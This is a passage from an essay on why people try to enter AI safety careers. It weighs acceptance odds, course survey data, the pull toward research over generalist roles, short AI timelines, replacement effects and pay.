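If she values her time at $40 an hour, applying costs her about $460. If the fellowship is worth $10,000 more to her than her other plans for those months, she breaks even at a 4.6 percent chance of getting in. Applying therefore makes sense for someone with average odds, even if she doesn't overrate herself. Her next application will also be quicker because she can reuse her answers to similar questions.

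Applicants can also find out the acceptance rates. The applicant who kept the log recorded a rate of around 5 to 8 percent for MATS, close to MATS's own figure. But someone careful enough to keep a log may be better informed than most applicants, and a fellowship's acceptance rate doesn't show how many jobs there are afterwards.

Applying again after a rejection is also not a clear sign of overconfidence. Returning applicants to MATS do better with mentors than first-time applicants, and their average application scores were higher.

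The closest thing to a measure of newcomers' beliefs comes from ARENA, a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety. The 29 participants in the January 2026 course rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 8.3 out of 10 on average before the course and 8.7 afterwards. In the previous round, ARENA reported a rise from 7.7 to 8.4. These ratings don't measure how likely participants think they are to get a job, since a participant can be sure that the field suits her and still think she has a one in ten chance of being hired. High ratings are also unsurprising because the organisers choose people partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety.

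The course seems to make people more confident. When ARENA asked them to name the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 of the 29 mentioned the confidence to take on technical AI safety work. ARENA also asked how accurately they had rated their own knowledge before the course. Roughly equal numbers said they had rated it too high, too low and about right, so by their own account they had no general tendency to overrate themselves.

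Self-doubt is common among people pursuing these careers. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* reports a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 20 hoped to work in AI safety and 17 already did. About 83 percent said they at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure while pursuing the career. They rated a lack of well-paid local jobs as the biggest obstacle. The respondents don't seem to take a job for granted. But people who doubt themselves can still be too hopeful if they overestimate the number of jobs, and the survey would have missed anyone who had already given up.

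Encouragement could mislead newcomers about their chances. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field from freelance web design. Two careers services told her that AI safety needed her skills, although she seldom saw advertisements for jobs that called for them. She redesigned websites for two organisations without pay, took a course and attended a conference, where people again told her that her skills were needed. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract. A newcomer who hears that the field needs her could mistake this for a forecast of her own success, as a PhD student may do with her supervisor's encouragement.

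Applicants may also find it hard to judge how they compare with others. A 2026 interview study covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single post. If five of those applicants met its requirements, each of the five would have a 20 percent chance and the rest would have none. An applicant who knew these figures would still have to work out whether she was one of the five, and nine interviewees said they didn't know what evidence of ability employers looked for. Newcomers to AI safety might therefore know how competitive the jobs are but misjudge their own standing, which is the reverse of the chemistry students' average error.

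It would be fairly easy to test whether the same forces draw newcomers into AI safety research. A researcher could use Ganguli and colleagues' two questions, asking people starting an introductory course to estimate their own chance of getting a paid AI safety job within two years and the share of their classmates who will get one. The researcher could then check both answers two years later. A survey of fellows would miss everyone who didn't get a fellowship.

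### Why so many choose research

Kairos and Constellation (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, argue that entry routes steer newcomers into research even when other work would suit them better. Kairos runs training programmes, including SPAR, and Constellation is the Berkeley centre that runs the Astra fellowship. In their experience, research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies for "generalists", such as programme managers, recruiters and chiefs of staff, may attract hundreds of applications, but often only 0 to 5 come from people who meet the main requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

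Hundreds of people apply for the jobs that employers find hardest to fill, so many newcomers evidently want them. The shortage is of applicants whom employers consider qualified, and that depends on what training is available and what employers require. The shortage therefore may not show that newcomers have a taste for research, although we would expect more of them to prepare for these jobs if they cared only about the mission.

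Most AI safety training is for researchers. Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships, which they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They also count roughly seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 places. Aspiring programme managers have no comparable sequence of courses and fellowships, and employers are reluctant to try out beginners in important posts.

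Newcomers who ask for advice will often hear about research programmes too. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders in the field how people should build their skills (*Survey results*, 2025). The programmes they mentioned most were BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European policy work, and then the research fellowships run by MATS and three other organisations. Someone who follows this advice could easily end up in research without strongly preferring it.

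Most of the jobs have also been in research. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do generalist work, about the same imbalance as in the training places. An older post, *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?*, counted only 28 entry-level software and research jobs in the United States, and two in communications. A newcomer who simply wanted a job would have had good reason to train as a researcher.

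Employers' requirements may also explain some of the shortage. A think tank manager replied to Kairos and Constellation's argument that a good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks. A co-author answered that newcomers to AI safety can take months, because they tend to start with mistaken ideas about its priorities. Several people quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* agreed with the manager. They suggested that a competent senior professional could learn the background in weeks, while the judgement and contacts that senior jobs require take years to build. If they are right, some applicants whom employers call unqualified could do the job after brief training.

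A communications worker who commented on Marais's account doubted that there was a shortage, reasoning that people wouldn't have to work unpaid for months if demand were so high. The commenter wrote that people should at least say that the field lacks "highly skilled generalists". That narrower claim is compatible with the figures from Kairos and Constellation, since employers can be short of excellent managers while having more than enough ordinary applicants. In interviews with employers and funders, MATS also found growing demand for people who manage projects across organisations and turn technical findings into action.

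Kairos and Constellation say they are fairly confident, based on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Their figures on applicants come from experience and anecdotes, and they don't name the organisations or give the results of each search. They say good generalists are harder to find than good researchers, but that they are not claiming generalists do more good. The post also advertises the Generator Residency, a three-month programme with 15 to 30 places for generalists in summer 2026, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But both also run research programmes, which makes their criticism of the emphasis on research more credible.

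Some newcomers care about which research they do. The applicant who kept the log disliked one fellowship because it assigns projects only after people have accepted a place, which the applicant called risky for anyone with "a clear agenda or topic". At ARENA, 15 of 29 participants said their favourite part was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model works internally, while four chose the week on testing models. Participants may have preferred the teaching that week, but many seem to have enjoyed a hard technical subject.

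None of this shows how much newcomers would give up to do research. To measure that, someone would have to offer the same people a research job and a management job with similar pay, prestige and training. The Generator Residency could provide a rougher test. If programmes like it attract many people who had been applying for research fellowships, those people were probably applying for the fellowships because those were the routes available.

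### What career changers say they want

The 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 mostly described being motivated by a mission. They cited concern about catastrophic risks, a wish to use their experience on important problems, and a sense of responsibility that several connected with having children, being later in their careers or working close to the technology. Their backgrounds included law, government, healthcare and software, and they had about 15 years of experience on average, with some having more than 30.

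Many had made large sacrifices. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring, often alongside a full-time job. One senior professional went through an eight-stage, eight-month selection process for a job managing a small team. Seven had come to feel they could not keep investing in the move, and five had put their energy into their own initiatives.

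These efforts are stronger evidence of commitment than a fellowship application. Three hundred hours at $60 an hour comes to $18,000. That is less than a tenth of what the former postdocs in industry studied by Kahn and Ginther lost over 15 years, but it is a lot to spend without any assurance of a job. The cost grows quickly for someone who has also given up a good salary.

The interviews can't show how common such commitment is. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' first article, on problems in recruitment. People who had looked into AI safety and quickly lost interest were unlikely to volunteer, and people who found a job easily had less reason to discuss those problems. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Since most of the professionals were looking for generalist work, their motives may differ from those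 of a recent graduate who wants to do technical research.

The interviewees also had reasons to emphasise the mission, since people who hope to work in a small field have little to gain by telling its members that they mainly need a job. Some probably did need one, since five thought that recent upheavals in government, charities and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for work. In the rule for entering, losing a good job lowers the value of the alternative, A, which can make a risky career worthwhile even if the person cares no more about AI safety than before.

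Fellowship applicants have a direct incentive to show the right priorities. MATS asks them to rank the risks from AI and scores each answer by how closely it matches a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that at least one mentor group ranked 15.1 percent of applicants scoring in the top fifth and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. Having taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity made almost no difference to whether an applicant was ranked. A high score may reflect real concern, but an applicant could also get one by reading what people in the field consider important.

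Larger surveys mostly cover topics other than why people enter AI safety. *EA Survey 2024*, for example, covers effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Many people have entered AI safety from this movement. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* records how important respondents consider different causes, but someone may rate a cause highly without wanting to work on it. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together surveys from 2021 and 2022. In one of these, most of 61 respondents planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship after an introductory course. Another covered what information and help people needed. These answers don't show how much the mission mattered to respondents compared with the work or the pay.

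A course can also create the wish to work in AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* followed 342 people who took its course in 2022. Only 18 were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. BlueDot later found, partly through a survey in January 2024, that 123 were working on it about full-time. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied. The course may have convinced them that the problem mattered, but interest in AI was growing everywhere during those years, and BlueDot had no similar group of people who hadn't taken the course to compare them with. Most of the 105 (85 people) had already been considering the career before they took the course.

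### When time seems short

A scientist who wants to cure a disease can usually expect it to remain a problem for decades. Many people in AI safety expect AI systems to become dangerously capable within a few years, so they think they have much less time. This belief changes the decision to enter the field, and chemistry has no close parallel to it.

Suppose that each year there is a chance h that it becomes too late for a new person to help, either because a disaster has happened or because others have settled the important questions. The chance that she can still help after t years is

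(1 − h)<sup>t</sup>.

If h, the chance each year that time runs out, is 10 percent, someone who needs one year to enter the field has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time. Someone who first spends eight years on a PhD and postdoc has a 43 percent chance. If h is 25 percent, those chances fall to 75 and 10 percent.

Suppose the longer training would triple her chance of getting a job. If h is 10 percent, she should train first, because 3 × 0.43 is 1.29, which is more than 0.90. If h is 25 percent, she should try now, because 3 × 0.10 is 0.30, which is less than 0.75. A person who believes time is short can therefore rationally accept much poorer odds today than she could get by waiting.

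Other expected changes could push her in the same direction. The employers MATS interviewed expected AI to reduce the number of junior technical jobs. If it does, a beginner who waits may find fewer openings. Rapid AI progress can also make her current career look less secure. Marais was already worried about how AI was changing web design when a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI development, drew her attention to the larger risks.

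However, short timelines weaken one argument for trying the work, which is that people learn whether it suits them. Someone who expects only the next five years to matter has little time to use that knowledge, so her decision must depend more on what she can contribute straight away.

A newcomer can also know the odds exactly and still enter because success would matter so much to her. About 4 percent of MATS applicants get in and go on to work in the field. If an applicant values what she gives up to try at 10 units, she breaks even when she values success at 250. Someone who thinks her work could help prevent a global catastrophe may value success far more than that.

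This argument can justify almost any odds. If her chance of success were 0.4 percent, success would have to be worth 2,500, and she could still believe that it was. She can check her chance of success against acceptance and placement rates, but nobody can tell her how much one more researcher reduces the risk of a catastrophe. If her decision depends on a guess that her impact would be huge, she could choose badly even if she knows her chance of success accurately.

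She also has to subtract what the next candidate would have done. In summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, one for every two offers it made. If her replacement would achieve 80 percent as much, success has to be worth 1,250 instead of 250 before her added contribution makes up for the 10 she gives up. Urgency makes the work more important whoever does it, so it multiplies the difference between what she and her replacement would achieve, and adds nothing if they would achieve the same.

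Neither she nor MATS can measure that difference well in advance, since applications poorly predict how mentors will later rate a fellow. She may be far better than the person on the waiting list, or slightly worse. Kairos and Constellation think the field now gains less from each additional researcher, especially from those outside the top 10 percent. They also think it plausible that AI will take over safety research sooner than most other work. A newcomer who accepts both points and could manage people well should probably consider work other than research.

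Yet Kairos and Constellation believe that anxiety about short timelines is one reason fewer people now aim for generalist jobs, though they don't explain how. People may feel that only direct work on the technical problem is urgent enough, or they may not want to spend time on a career without a clear path.

Replacement matters less for anyone who creates jobs, for example by founding an organisation or becoming a senior researcher who can supervise others. But learning to supervise takes years, so a junior researcher who expects to have only a few years to help can't count on much of that benefit.

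Urgency can also make newcomers easier to exploit, much as a sense of duty does with zookeepers. Marais had heard concerns about people who work unpaid in the hope of getting a job and feel they ought to make sacrifices for the cause, whereas the zookeepers had paid jobs.

### Pay and interest in the technology

People also want AI safety jobs for ordinary reasons such as pay, so comparing the field with academic science can overstate the importance of mission. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* gives salaries of roughly $100,000 to $350,000 a year, depending on experience. Kahn and Ginther's biomedical postdocs earned a median of about $45,000 a year in 2013 dollars. Training in AI safety can also pay well, since MATS's stipend works out to $1,600 a week.

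An AI safety job could offer a large pay rise to a biology graduate facing a postdoc, while the same salary might be a pay cut for a software engineer at a major AI company. We therefore can't tell from AI safety salaries how much people sacrifice for the mission unless we also know what each of them could earn elsewhere.

People may also enter because they find AI fascinating. One ARENA participant called AI safety "the most important and most interesting area" for their skills. The skills ARENA teaches are useful for developing AI in general, and its organisers try to select people who will use them for safety. A commenter on Marais's account had seen people worry that fellowships such as MATS train talented researchers who then go to work for companies like xAI.

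Some fellows move into work that makes AI more capable. MATS listed three in its 2024 alumni report, including one on the Anthropic team that handles the first and largest stage of training its models. Three people are too few to suggest that most fellows were using safety as a route into the industry, though the survey could have missed others. In MATS's table of results from its 2025 alumni survey, about 95 percent of respondents work at an AI safety organisation and about 81 percent at a leading AI company, so at least three-quarters must be in both groups. The table doesn't show how many do safety work at those companies.

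A researcher could measure how much the mission is worth to people, in pay, by using Scott Stern's method of comparing several job offers made to the same person. If an engineer has offers from a safety non-profit, a company's safety team and the same company's product team, the salaries she turns down show how much more she would have to earn to give up the job she chose. She might choose a safety job because its problems are more interesting, so the researcher would also have to ask how much she expected to enjoy each job.
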